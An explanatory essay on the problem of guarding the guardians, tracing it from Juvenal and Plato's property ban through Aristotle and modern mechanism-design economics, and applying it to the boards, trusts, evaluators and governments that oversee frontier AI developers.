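# Guardian Incorruptibility Arguments and Who Should Oversee AI Developers

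## What is the problem of guarding the guardians, and who oversees AI developers now?

The problem of guarding the guardians is how to control people whose job is to control others. It arises when people cannot check a powerful body themselves and appoint an overseer to do it, as shareholders rely on auditors and citizens rely on judges and regulators. Overseers, or guardians, may take money from the body they oversee, make friends there, fear it, or hope for a job in it. Since Plato, philosophers, constitution-writers and economists have proposed remedies that include bans on guardians owning property, short terms of office, divided powers and secret second inspections. The problem now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their products may affect everyone, and very few outsiders can see what happens inside the companies.

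Suppose the public does not trust a company to report the dangers of its own product, so it appoints an inspector. The public still cannot see inside the company and must now rely on the inspector's word. If the inspector likes money and dislikes trouble much as the people in the company do, the public has the same reasons to doubt the inspector. A second inspector can watch the first and a third can watch the second, but the same doubt applies to each new inspector. Hurwicz (2007) observed in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available". He added that sharing guardians among several clients may not help either, because the capacity for guarding can run out.

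This regress depends on two assumptions. The first is that overseers are no more trustworthy than the people they watch. Plato rejected this, and in the *Republic* he has Glaucon call it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The second is that each overseer must be watched by a higher one, without end. Hurwicz denied this because a chain of overseers may end in voters or form a circle.

### From Juvenal's household to Mill's government

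The Latin phrase *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* ("who will guard the guards themselves?") was originally about adultery. It comes from *Satire 6*, the Roman poet Juvenal's vicious attack on the women of Rome. In the poem, old friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors. The speaker replies that someone would then have to guard the guards, because the wife "arranges accordingly and begins with them".

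Modern editors regard those lines as a later insertion at that point in the poem. In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, found a manuscript with 34 extra lines, including a longer version of the same passage, and scholars still argue over whether Juvenal wrote them. The longer version is more interesting for anyone designing an inspection. In it the guards get "paid in kind" for their silence, and "participation seals their lips". A guard who has joined in the offence cannot report the wife without reporting himself, which gives him a lasting reason to stay silent that a single bribe might not.

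Hurwicz gives a modern case with the same mechanism. Staff at an agency he does not name took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. The agency had at least three levels of guardians, and each payment gave the level above its own reason to keep quiet. It took officials from outside the chain, who had careers to advance, to break it up. So adding a layer of oversight does nothing by itself if the new layer can share the bribes.

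People often wrongly credit the line to Plato, and they nearly always use it about politics. James Mill, the philosopher and father of John Stuart Mill, used it that way in 1835, in a passage that appears in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Who are to watch the watchmen?*. Mill argued that somebody must hold the powers of government and that whoever holds them has "infinite temptations to abuse them", so the people must appoint watchmen. He saw no alternative to having "the people themselves" watch the watchmen, which in practice meant regular elections and a free press.

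Mill's answer ends the regress with the people who bear the harm, which is sensible because they have the least to gain from betraying their own interests. But voters can dismiss a guardian only for failures they can see. They notice a new tax or a lost war, but they are unlikely to notice that an AI model has a dangerous ability its maker's tests missed. A free press helps only as far as journalists can get the evidence.

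### Four ways an overseer fails

Corruption is only part of what goes wrong with overseers. Four failures need separating, because they call for different cures:

- Bribery: the overseer accepts something of value for looking away, as the staff of Hurwicz's agency did.
- Capture: the overseer comes to serve the body under watch. A congressional inquiry into the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX reported in 2020 that managers at the US aviation regulator had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest.
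- Fear of reprisal: the overseer sees the fault and expects to suffer for naming it. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he was back four days later and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls.
- Incompetence: the overseer looks honestly and misses it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined Bernard Madoff's business several times, after detailed tips, without finding his enormous fraud.

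The OpenAI directors did act, so fear did not keep them silent. But later directors can see from their case what they may lose by acting. The reasons for the board's decision, and for its defeat, remain in dispute.

Incorruptibility means that an overseer lacks either the motive or the opportunity to betray the task. It can come from the person, if no offer or threat would sway them, or from an arrangement that leaves even an ordinary person little to gain by cheating. Incorruptibility protects against bribery, capture and fear, which all affect what the overseer wants or dares to report, but it does not protect against incompetence. Incorruptible examiners could also have missed Madoff's fraud if they did not know which records to request. Incorruptibility and competence are even somewhat in tension, because the easiest way to find an overseer without ties to an industry is to pick someone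 who has never worked in it.

People arguing about these failures often confuse conflict of interest, capture and collusion. A conflict of interest is a private stake that could bias an overseer's judgement, whether or not it does. An inspector has one as soon as she buys shares in the company she inspects. Capture means that an overseer serves those it oversees instead of the public. It can result from money, the hope of a later job, dependence on the company for information, or an outlook that both sides have come to share after years of meetings. It can happen without anyone proposing anything improper. Collusion is a side deal, explicit or tacit, between an overseer and those it oversees, at the expense of those the overseer serves.

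Juvenal's guards collude with the wife knowing whose side they are supposed to be on, whereas a captured regulator may be sincere, so the two problems may need different remedies. A surprise second inspection can expose a colluding inspector because his report differs from what he saw. It will do much less against capture if the second inspector comes from the same profession, shares the first's assumptions, and would have written the same report in good faith.

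### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have long had to argue about this problem, because investors rely on auditors paid by the companies they audit. The profession considers an auditor independent in fact when no outside influence compromises her judgement, and independent in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant circumstances would see no good reason to doubt her independence.

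Independence in fact and the appearance of independence can exist separately. An auditor who holds shares in a client may still report its losses accurately. She is then independent in fact, but nobody has any reason to believe it. Juvenal's guards have the opposite problem, because they appear independent but are not.

It matters that an overseer appears independent as well as being independent, for two reasons. First, rules can only cover what outsiders can observe, and nobody can observe a state of mind. A ban on shareholdings or gifts is therefore in effect a rule about appearance, made in the hope that actual independence will follow. Second, an overseer's report is only useful if people who cannot check it believe it. Rules about appearance can catch interests that leave a record, such as shareholdings, but they usually miss friendships and unspoken hopes of employment.

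A recent case shows how the question can arise without any wrongdoing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a trust that can elect most of its board. In August 2026 one of the trustees, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing in Kahn's account suggests that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But outsiders cannot verify whether it did, which is the problem that independence in appearance is meant to avoid.

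### Who oversees AI developers in December 2026

Stokel-Walker asks who "actually gets to say no" when an AI company's commercial interests conflict with its stated mission. Three kinds of overseer have some claim to that authority.

Company boards, and the trusts or foundations behind some of them, are the overseers closest to AI developers' decisions. Shareholders elect most boards, but at Anthropic a trust chooses the majority of directors, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. The company pays its directors, often in shares. Formally, they can stop almost anything the company does, because a board can dismiss the chief executive.

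Outside evaluators test a company's models, and auditors check its claims against a standard and report a conclusion that others rely on. The developer usually chooses them and sets by contract what they may see. Some charge the developer a fee, while others are funded by donations. They can publish a warning or refuse to endorse a claim, but they generally cannot stop a release themselves and depend on someone with more power to act.

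Governments are the third kind of overseer. Voters elect the politicians who appoint the regulators, and taxpayers fund the regulators' work. A government can fine a developer, take it to court and, where the law allows, keep a model off the market.

Of these, only governments have an authority that does not begin with the developer's consent. Even the trust at Anthropic, which the company designed to be independent, began with that consent. Under the design set out in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company's board picked the first trustees, who were to have no financial interest in the company and to elect their own successors. According to a later Anthropic announcement, the trustees now choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". It is hard to see who else could have picked the first trustees, and a company would have had to start this way whether it wanted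 a strict overseer or a mild one.

Outsiders can't always tell what an overseer has the power to stop. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, says the trust can halt company decisions. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust listed power over board seats and a right to notice of certain major changes, but no general veto.

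### Why the stakes are unusual

Much of this would apply to a bank or an aircraft maker, but frontier AI developers differ partly in the amount of money involved. Anthropic ended its first day as a listed company, 19 November 2026, with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). One hundred-thousandth of that is $17.5 million, more than most inspectors will earn in their lives. OpenAI was in early talks in September about a funding round that could value it at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*.

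A side deal becomes possible when an overseer's silence is worth more to the company than the overseer would want in return for the risk and the guilt. The risk and guilt are much the same in any industry, but the value of silence grows with the company and may be very large here. Anthropic's market value fell by about a quarter of a trillion dollars between late morning and the close on that first day, in ordinary trading with no scandal. A credible public warning about a model could plausibly cost shareholders many times the annual budget of whoever issued it. These sums indicate how large the temptation could be, but they are not evidence that anyone has made such a deal.

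Overseers can also have a financial stake in the company they oversee without having done anything improper. The foundation that controls OpenAI held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Holding back a profitable product could therefore shrink the foundation's own endowment.

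Another problem is that few people could do the job. Judging a frontier model takes largely the same skills as building one, and the developers employ many of the people who have them. A strict rule against past employment, shareholdings and close friendships would exclude much of the field. The membership of Anthropic's trust suggests what happens when overseers are chosen from further outside it. In October 2026, according to Kahn's list, the members were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They have experience of large institutions, but none of them made a career in AI research, so they will have to rely on advice for technical questions. If that advice comes mainly from the company, relying on it could allow the company to capture its overseers.

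Secrecy makes all of this harder to detect. Developers keep their training methods and many internal test results confidential, in part for good reasons, since rivals could copy the methods and criminals could exploit an unrepaired security flaw. Oversight arrangements can be secret too. The agreement that governs Anthropic's trust is not public, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so outsiders can only presume that it gives a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust. An evaluator who passes a model too easily, on evidence that nobody else is allowed to see, might never have to explain the mistake, as an aircraft inspector who misses a fault may have to after a crash.

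## Why did Plato forbid the guardians to own property?

Plato forbade the guardians to own property because he thought that armed rulers with houses and money of their own would use their power to get more. He argues this in the *Republic* (Plato, translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), a dialogue of the fourth century BCE in which Socrates designs an imaginary city. The guardians are the city's rulers and soldiers. Unlike auditors, who watch another powerful body, they hold power themselves, and nobody else in the city is strong enough to stop them. Scholars cite the text by Stephanus numbers, the page numbers of a Renaissance edition, so "416d" refers to the same lines in every translation.

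### The remark about drunkenness and the tests of character

Glaucon's remark that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard (403e) comes from a conversation about drinking. Socrates has just said that a guardian is the last person who may get drunk "and not know where on earth he is". Shorey notes that a small Greek word in Glaucon's remark stresses what follows from the meaning of "guardian". On this reading, Glaucon is saying that somebody who needs looking after is, by definition, unfit to look after others. The remark sounds like a refusal to worry about corrupt rulers, but it leaves the city still having to find people who are fit.

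Plato selects the rulers by testing character (412b–414b). They should be the older guardians who care most about the city. Plato reasons that people take most care of what they love, and are most likely to love something whose interests they believe they share. But a person can lose that conviction without meaning to. He may forget it over time, be argued out of it, give it up because of pain, or fall under the spell of pleasure or fear. The city therefore watches its candidates from childhood. It sets them tasks that make it easy to forget the conviction or to fall for a bad argument, then hardships and contests, and then frights and pleasures, much as a trainer leads colts towards noise to see whether they shy. Those who pass as children, youths and adults become rulers, and receive honours in life and splendid funerals. Plato then calls only these older rulers guardians in the strict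 sense and the younger soldiers their helpers, though the rules on property cover both.

A city would learn far more about candidates from watching them under temptation for years than from an interview or a signed declaration, and these tests cover fear and persuasion as well as greed. But they cannot reproduce the temptation of supreme power, because whoever runs the test still has power over the candidate. A candidate who resists every temptation at thirty, with examiners watching, may still give way at sixty, when nobody is above him.

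### Watchdogs, wolves and the ban

Socrates compares the soldiers to sheepdogs. He says it would be monstrous for shepherds to raise dogs that became like wolves and attacked the sheep out of hunger, indiscipline or some other bad condition (416a). The soldiers are stronger than the other citizens and could likewise turn from allies into "savage masters". The chief safeguard against this would be a really good education. Glaucon answers that the soldiers have surely had one. Socrates replies that he and Glaucon cannot properly claim to know that, and that a thoughtful person would also arrange the guardians' houses and possessions so as not to tempt them to wrong the citizens (416b–d).

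The arrangements that follow (416d–417b) are strict:

- Guardians own nothing beyond what is indispensable.
- They have no house or storeroom that others cannot enter at will.
- The other citizens supply their food as a wage, set so that the guardians end the year with neither a surplus nor a shortage.
- They eat together and live like soldiers on campaign.
- They may not touch gold or silver, wear it, drink from it or stay under the same roof with it.

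The ban on precious metals applies only to the guardians, and Socrates gives a religious reason for it. He says they already have divine gold in their souls and should not mix it with human gold. This recalls the earlier "noble lie", a story he hopes the whole city will come to believe, in which a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the helpers, and iron and brass into farmers and craftsmen (414b–415c). He also gives a political reason that does not depend on the story. Once guardians acquire land, houses and coin, they will be householders and farmers instead of guardians, and will become "despots and enemies instead of allies of the other citizens" (translated by Lane, 2023, in *Plato and the Idea of Political Office*). They will then spend their lives plotting, and fear the townspeople more than any foreign army.

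Most of the rules limit what guardians may have, but the rule about open storerooms lets people check whether the guardians have kept to those limits. A city with this rule hardly needs an inspector of guardians' wealth, because any neighbour can walk in and look. Plato does not say here what should happen to a guardian caught with silver.

It also matters that the guardians' upkeep comes from the people they protect, whom they later in the dialogue call their paymasters and supporters (463b). Lane sees this as one root of the idea of a public servant. She also sees a difficult balance, since guardians should regard themselves as hired by the public without becoming mere tools of whoever pays them.

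### Will the guardians be miserable?

Adeimantus objects at once that the city really belongs to the guardians, yet they get no benefit from it, such as land, fine houses or gold (419a). He says they are like hired mercenaries, with nothing to do but keep watch. Before answering, Socrates strengthens the objection by adding that the guardians receive only food and no pay, so they cannot take private trips or give presents to their mistresses.

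He replies that he would not be surprised if such people turned out to be the happiest of all, but that the founders are trying to make the whole city happy, not one class in it (420b). He compares them to a painter who colours a statue's eyes black, so that they look like eyes, even though purple is the most beautiful pigment and eyes are the most beautiful part. One could dress farmers in robes of state and put potters on couches to drink by the fire, but then the city would have no farmers or potters. Guardians who only seem to be guardians destroy the city, whereas cobblers who only pretend to be cobblers do it little damage (421a).

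Plato follows this with an argument about craftsmen that bears on how much to pay a guardian (421d–422a). A potter who grows rich becomes idle and careless, and a potter who is too poor to buy tools makes bad pots. So wealth can ruin work even when no one is bribed. This is a second reason to give guardians an upkeep with neither surplus nor shortage, and it counts against citing Plato to support paying overseers as little as possible.

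Plato returns to the guardians' happiness in Book V and argues that they live a better life than Olympic victors, because the prize they win is the safety of the whole city, and the public supports them and their children and honours them at death (465d–466c). This is a much stronger answer than the one about the statue, but it depends on the guardians' wanting that prize. Plato warns that a guardian who adopts a "senseless and childish opinion about happiness" will try to use his power to take everything in the city for himself.

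### From property to families

Plato worried that a guardian who wanted nothing for himself might still want a great deal for his children. In the story of the metals, rulers must send their own children down among the farmers and craftsmen, without pity, if the children have brass or iron in them (415b–c). In Book V he goes much further and abolishes separate families among the guardians. Men and women of the class share partners and children, so that no guardian knows which child is his or her own.

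Plato's stated aim is unity (462a–464d). He argues that a city is best governed when most of its people say "mine" and "not mine" of the same things, just as the whole person feels the pain of an injured finger. Because the guardians share families, any guardian might be related to any other, and so will treat each of them as a brother, a parent or a child. Plato says that this rule and the property ban both make the guardians "more truly guardians", because they stop each man from "dragging off to his own house" whatever he can get.

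### The argument in four premises

Without the dogs and the divine gold, the argument runs as follows:

1. A guardian with private property or a family has a household whose interests can differ from the city's, and so has divided loyalties.
2. Guardians are stronger than everyone else, so those with divided loyalties will in time turn their strength on the citizens, as a hungry dog turns on the flock.
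3. Education makes this less likely, but nobody can be sure enough of it to rely on it alone.
4. Guardians who have no private stake have no motive to prey on the citizens.

So the law should deny guardians private property and separate families.

The doubt about education is hard to reconcile with 403e if Glaucon meant there that good guardians need no check. If he was only saying what the word "guardian" implies, the two passages are consistent, since 403e describes what a guardian should be and the later passage describes precautions in case the people chosen fall short. But the property ban is still a kind of guard, because the law partly replaces a second watchman.

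The philosopher Karl Popper accused Plato in 1945 of never asking how institutions could stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. Lane answers that the property laws were an attempt to do this, and that Plato applied them even to rulers he assumed to be wise and just. She seems right about the property ban, since nobody would write such laws for people he trusted completely. Plato is harder to defend on enforcement. In Lane's reconstruction, trainee philosophers hold offices between the ages of 35 and 50 under the supervision of older philosophers who have passed the same trials, so nobody certifies himself. But nobody outside the class supervises the older philosophers, and Lane concedes that a group which chooses its own successors "risks becoming a self-certifying cabal".

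### Aristotle's objections

Aristotle, who studied under Plato, attacked the scheme in the second book of his *Politics*. He doubted that people who lost their private things would transfer their care to common ones. "Every one thinks chiefly of his own, hardly at all of the common interest," he writes, and people neglect a duty that they expect someone else to perform, which is why many servants can be less use than a few. He argues that if every guardian shares the same thousand sons, each will leave the boys to the other fathers. Aristotle calls such affection "watery", like a little sweet wine mixed into a great deal of water.

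Plato meant the ban on property to leave guardians with only the city to care about, but Aristotle points out that they may simply care about fewer things. This objection damages Plato's case more than the complaint that the scheme is impractical. A guardian with no private interests has no reason to steal, but he may also have no strong reason to stay awake on watch. The objection is weaker where a particular guardian is responsible for a particular task, because he cannot assume that someone else will do it. Plato's fixed trials and supervised offices for younger guardians partly meet this condition.

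Another objection is that Plato mistakes the cause of strife. He expected lawsuits and quarrels to disappear among people who own nothing but their bodies (464d). Aristotle replies that these evils come from "the wickedness of human nature", not from property, and that people who share things quarrel more than people who do not, as travelling companions do. He would keep ownership private and teach citizens to share the use of what they own, as the Spartans did with their horses and dogs. He also finds it odd that Plato, with such faith in education, should try to improve people by rearranging their property. Plato's doubt about whether the guardians' education really was a good one (416b) answers that last point fairly well. Aristotle's point about human nature defeats the hope that the ban will make guardians good, but Plato could accept it and still keep the ban, since a bad man may do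 less harm if he has no estate to enlarge.

Aristotle also argues that the scheme puts two hostile states inside one, with the guardians as "a mere occupying garrison". It keeps the same people in power permanently, because the gold in a soul does not move from one person to another, and he thinks this is dangerous among spirited warriors. He would have citizens who are equals take turns in office. The scheme also makes the guardians unhappy, and he thinks the happiness of the whole city cannot excuse this, because a city cannot be happy if none of its parts are. He contrasts happiness with evenness, which a number can have when its parts do not, as eight is the sum of three and five.

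In his notes, Shorey calls the complaint about happiness captious and observes that Aristotle uses Plato's answer to it later in the *Politics*. Aristotle also ignores the comparison with Olympic victors. The charge about permanent rulers is harder to dismiss, because a property ban limits what rulers can take while in power but provides no way to remove a ruler who goes wrong in some other way.

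### What the ban removes and what it leaves

If the guardians obey the ban, they have little reason to take bribes, because they cannot spend the money, hide it or leave it to their children. The ban also covers all wealth, so nobody has to work out which holdings might conflict with which duties, as people must under modern rules on officials' shareholdings. But guardians without a private stake can still have a motive to harm the citizens, because people want other things besides money.

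Plato's guardians want honour, and he rewards them with it. The city crowns them, gives them front seats and buries them magnificently. Honour has an advantage over money because the public gives it and can withhold it. But the public can honour only what it sees, so a guardian who cares about his reputation has a reason to hide a mistake that a guardian who cared only for money might admit.

Banning property does not address the desire for power. As Lane explains it, Plato's answer is to trust only people who do not want power or privileges. Requiring poverty is a poor way to find them, because it deters people who love money, but someone who loves power may willingly accept a bare room and plain food to get it.

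Plato's rules strengthen friendship among the guardians. He makes every guardian a possible brother or father of every other, and he counts it as a gain that accusations among them will vanish (464d). But when outsiders cannot overrule a body, an accusation by a colleague is one of the few ways misconduct could come to light. A guardian who discovered that another had abused his position would have to denounce someone he regards as family. Aristotle thought that common families would weaken affection. If he was right, the guardians would be less reluctant to accuse each other, but also less united than Plato wanted.

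Conviction can also lead the guardians into error. The tests select people who hold firmly to the belief that they must do "what they at any time believe to be best for the state" (413c). Plato is not asking for stubbornness, since he allows that a person may willingly give up a false belief on learning better. But the tests favor candidates who resist persuasion, and from the outside a guardian who resists a trick looks much like one who resists a good argument. If all the guardians share a mistaken idea of the city's interest, taking away their property will not correct it, and may even make them more confident, since they will know that nobody has paid them to think it.

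A ban on property also affects who is willing to serve. This hardly matters in the *Republic*, where the city picks the guardians as children and later compels its philosophers to take their turn at ruling. Where people can refuse, the ban will put off some who are greedy and some who are merely in debt or have children to support. Those who remain will include the devoted, people with no better prospects, and anyone who wants the position for reasons other than money.

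### Private land and public audit in the *Laws*

Plato did not expect the ban to last forever, even in his ideal city. In Book VIII of the *Republic*, the guardians eventually split into factions, divide the land and houses among themselves, enslave the people they used to protect and hoard gold in secret (547b–548a). Plato relaxes the ban in his last dialogue, the *Laws*. There, an unnamed Athenian planning a new colony in Crete gives each citizen a plot of land and a household. He says farming in common would be too much for people with the birth and upbringing he is assuming (740a). Citizens still may not own gold or silver, but officials have farms and families like other citizens.

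Scholars disagree about how far this is a retreat from the *Republic*. The Athenian calls his city second best, after one in which friends have everything in common, and most readers have taken that best city to be the *Republic*'s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026), by Christopher Bobonich and Katherine Meadows, rejects this identification because the best city in the *Laws* extends common ownership to everybody, whereas the *Republic* lets farmers and craftsmen keep private property. Their supplement, *Arguments for the Traditional Interpretation of 5.739E–740A*, replies to defenders of the older view, including Ernest Barker, who thought Plato was remembering his earlier scheme loosely. Bobonich and Meadows's reading follows the wording more closely. On either reading, Plato is now planning for officials who have private interests, so he needs another safeguard.

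Plato is also more explicit about the danger in his later *Laws* (Plato, translated by R. G. Bury, 1926). He writes that no mortal soul that is young and answers to nobody can bear supreme power without being ruined by it (691c), and that the oaths earlier lawgivers relied on were not enough to restrain a young king. A later passage extends the warning to rulers with full knowledge of what is right (875a–c). The historian of philosophy Gregory Vlastos attributed this to Plato's bad experience with Dionysius the Younger, the tyrant of Syracuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds the explanation weak, because Plato thought Dionysius was badly educated and so could have learned little from him about how a true philosopher would behave.

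The new safeguard is a board of examiners who audit every official (945b–948b). Athens already audited its office-holders, but Plato wants better auditors than Athens had. According to a 2026 review in the journal sehepunkte, Lane's 2023 book *Of Rule and Office* finds that Plato comes explicitly close to Juvenal's question in the opening lines of this passage. There the Athenian asks who could competently examine officials who go crooked under the weight of the job, and admits that it is not easy to find "an officer of officers".

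Plato's procedure for choosing examiners begins with an assembly of the whole city after the summer solstice. Each citizen names the man, other than himself, whom he thinks best among those aged fifty or over, and repeated votes cut the list down to three. The city appoints twelve examiners in the first year and three more each year after that, and they serve until they are seventy-five. They live in a sacred precinct, divide the work of examining the public offices among themselves, and post in the marketplace the punishment or fine each official should receive. An official who thinks the verdict unjust can appeal to a court of select judges. If he wins, he may prosecute the examiners, and if he loses, his penalty doubles.

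The examiners get honours that no other citizen has, including laurel crowns, front seats at every festival and a vaulted stone tomb. Anyone may accuse an examiner of becoming corrupt, and if the court convicts him, he loses his office, his privileges and his place in the tomb. Plato here uses the love of honour, which the property ban left alone, to give examiners a reason to stay honest. This works only as long as somebody is willing to accuse them.

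It is unclear whether anybody would be willing to accuse an examiner. An accuser who wins less than a fifth of the votes pays a fine, from two minas for the poorest class of citizen to twelve for the richest, and the court includes the other living examiners. These rules would discourage malicious charges, but they would also discourage some honest ones, and examiners would have to judge a colleague they live with. Still, an audit can catch an official who was lazy, stupid or overconfident, which no ban on property can do, and it gives people outside the board a way to start proceedings.

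### When the argument goes through

Plato's argument works best where money is the main thing that could corrupt an overseer. It applies much less to an overseer who is afraid, loves the job too much, or has come to see the world the way the people being overseen do.

People outside the guardians' circle must also be able to see whether the guardians are keeping the rule. Plato met this condition for gold and grain by requiring open storerooms. Inspecting a storeroom would not reveal a promise of a future job, and Plato could ignore such promises only because his guardians served for life and had nowhere else to go. Anthropic's trustees were to have no financial interest in the company, and one of them has since gone to work for it.

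The overseers also need a secure living, and it should come from the people they protect. If those they oversee can cut off their pay, a ban on private wealth makes the overseers easier to pressure, because someone with no savings cannot afford to lose the post. Enough capable people must also be willing to serve on these terms, or the city must be able to compel them, as Plato's city could.

Even then, the ban supports a narrower conclusion than Plato drew in the *Republic*, because it removes only one strong motive for betraying the public. A guardian may have other motives or may simply be mistaken, so somebody still has to examine what the guardian did.

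## Can a chain of overseers ever end?

A chain of overseers can end, but the conditions are hard to meet when a lot of money is at stake. In Plato's last proposal, examiners audit every official in the city. This doesn't quite meet the conditions, because the court that tries a corrupt examiner includes the other examiners. Since the 1970s, economists have assumed that most guardians can be bribed and asked what would still make honesty the better choice for them.

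### Enforcers have illegal moves too

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for founding mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested people produce the result the rule-maker wants. Economists in this field treat a set of rules as a game, with a list of moves for each player and a result for each combination of moves. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when none could do better by changing only their own move. Some economists have argued that rules with such an equilibrium enforce themselves, because nobody gains by departing from it.

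Hurwicz denied this, because the argument compares only legal moves. A bidder in a sealed auction may be unable to improve her bid but still gain by bribing the clerk to open her rivals' envelopes. Hurwicz called the game that includes such moves the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when players find the illegal moves less attractive than the legal ones. But the clerk and his supervisor are also players in the true game, with illegal moves of their own.

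A few rules need no human enforcer. Hurwicz mentioned devices in car parks that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. When people enforce the rules, he thought the chain of overseers could close into a circle. In his example, one guard looks after some treasure, a second checks on the first, a third checks on the second, and the first also checks on the third.

Hurwicz's circle works only if watching people makes them truthful, and the main reason to doubt it is that watching may not. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that each guard has indirect control over his own monitor. The first guard could steal from the treasure and offer to overlook the third guard's lapses if the third overlooks the second's failure to report the theft. Writers of constitutions have tried to prevent such deals by giving the branches of government rival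 interests.

The chain can also end with a person. Hurwicz coined the term "intervenor" for someone whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who has the power, money, charisma or standing to restrain the guardians below. An intervenor needs both, because an honest clerk whom nobody listens to cannot clean up a corrupt department. Hurwicz thought that intervenors exist but are rare, and that Glaucon had assumed all guardians were intervenors. His evidence was "casual empiricism", or everyday observation. This is a fair reply to Juvenal's pessimism, but it gives no way to tell an intervenor from someone who would take a large enough bribe but has not yet been offered one.

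### Expectations that sustain themselves

Roger Myerson, who shared the prize with Hurwicz, suggested another way to think about enforcement in *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009), using an idea called a curb set. A curb set is a collection of moves for each player that includes all of that player's best moves if he expects the others to stay within the set. If the set includes punishing people who break the rules, and punishing those who fail to punish, the rules can last without a highest guardian.

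If everyone in an inspectorate expects colleagues to report bribes, an inspector who learns that a colleague has taken one will report it, because a third inspector may report them both if she keeps quiet. In another inspectorate with the same laws and pay, everyone expects silence, so she keeps quiet because speaking up would only bring her trouble. Each pattern sustains itself, and which one people settle into depends partly on a focal point, the economists' term for anything that leads everyone to expect the same behaviour, such as a tradition or a written constitution.

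*Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017), a set of MIT teaching slides, gives a simple model of how an organisation could tip from mostly honest to mostly corrupt, or back. It assumes that the chance of catching a corrupt official equals the share of officials who are honest. If the bribe equals the pay an official would lose by being dismissed, taking bribes is profitable once more than half of the officials are corrupt. If the bribe is three times as large, it is profitable once more than a quarter are. A temporary crackdown can therefore have a permanent effect if it brings the corrupt share below the tipping point. By the same reasoning, an honest inspectorate could become corrupt if the industry it watches grew rich enough to offer much larger bribes.

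This account is better at explaining how honest institutions last than how they start. The staff of a new oversight body have no history from which to learn what to expect of each other. People also still have to trust the leader. Myerson concludes that only promises of large future rewards can deter high officials from abusing their power, and that the leader must be credibly committed to keeping those promises.

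### What it costs to make honesty pay

How large must the reward be? Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, gave the classic answer. Suppose an overseer earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* in her next-best job. Someone offers her a bribe *b*, which she will keep whatever happens. If she takes it, her employer finds out and dismisses her with probability *p*. Her prospects are:

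- If she stays honest: *w*
- If she takes the bribe: *b* + (1 − *p*)*w* + *pv*

Honesty pays at least as well when *w* ≥ *b* + (1 − *p*)*w* + *pv*, which simplifies to:

*p*(*w* − *v*) ≥ *b*

The left side is what she can expect to lose by taking the bribe, and the right side is what she gains. The difference *w* − *v* is the wage premium, the amount by which the job pays more than the alternative. To keep her honest, the premium must be at least *b*/*p*. With invented figures, the premiums are:

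| Chance of dismissal | Premium to resist a $20,000 bribe | Premium to resist a $5 million bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $500 million |
| 10% | $200,000 | $50 million |
| 50% | $40,000 | $10 million |

The premium covers her whole expected time in the job, so $200,000 might mean an extra $20,000 a year for ten years, ignoring interest. A city could afford that for a building inspector. Nobody is going to pay an AI evaluator an extra $50 million, yet a $5 million bribe would be a small sum for a developer worth more than a trillion dollars. In Olken's slightly different version, a corrupt official who is caught also loses the bribe. At a 10% chance of detection, this lowers the two premiums only to $180,000 and $45 million.

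An employer can change the other terms too. A fine or prison sentence adds to what the overseer stands to lose. So does guilt, and Hurwicz's intervenor is in effect someone whose guilt would outweigh any bribe. Plato's property ban lowers *b* by making a bribe nearly worthless to the guardian. But a guardian with no property also has less to lose, so if he does find a use for the money, he has no wage premium to deter him.

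Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example about managers that follows the same logic. A project costs 100 and brings in 240 if it succeeds. Its chance of success is one-half if the manager is diligent, and one-quarter if he abuses the position for a private benefit worth 30. Diligence is worthwhile for the manager only if success leaves him at least 120 better off than failure. That is four times the benefit of the abuse, because failure is only weak evidence of abuse. With these figures, the investors can expect a profit only if the manager has more than 40 of his own money at risk.

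Becker and Stigler also proposed recovering the cost of the premium by selling the job. An overseer who pays an entry fee equal to the premium earns only the market wage overall but still has a lot to lose. In theory, the employer could then raise both the premium and the fee, and save money by making audits extremely rare. But someone would then have to oversee the employer, because, as Olken points out, an employer who has collected a large fee is tempted to dismiss honest overseers without cause.

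Some evidence supports the part of the condition that multiplies pay by the chance of detection. Olken describes a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky of public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where a crackdown on corruption began in 1996. The prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by 14.6% during the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and were still 9.7% below their original level during the next seven. Hospitals whose purchasing officers earned more than they probably would have elsewhere had clearly larger price falls only in the second period. This fits the condition fairly well, because high pay deters nobody when detection is very unlikely and may be unnecessary when it is nearly certain. But the temptations in hospital purchasing were far smaller than those an AI company could offer.

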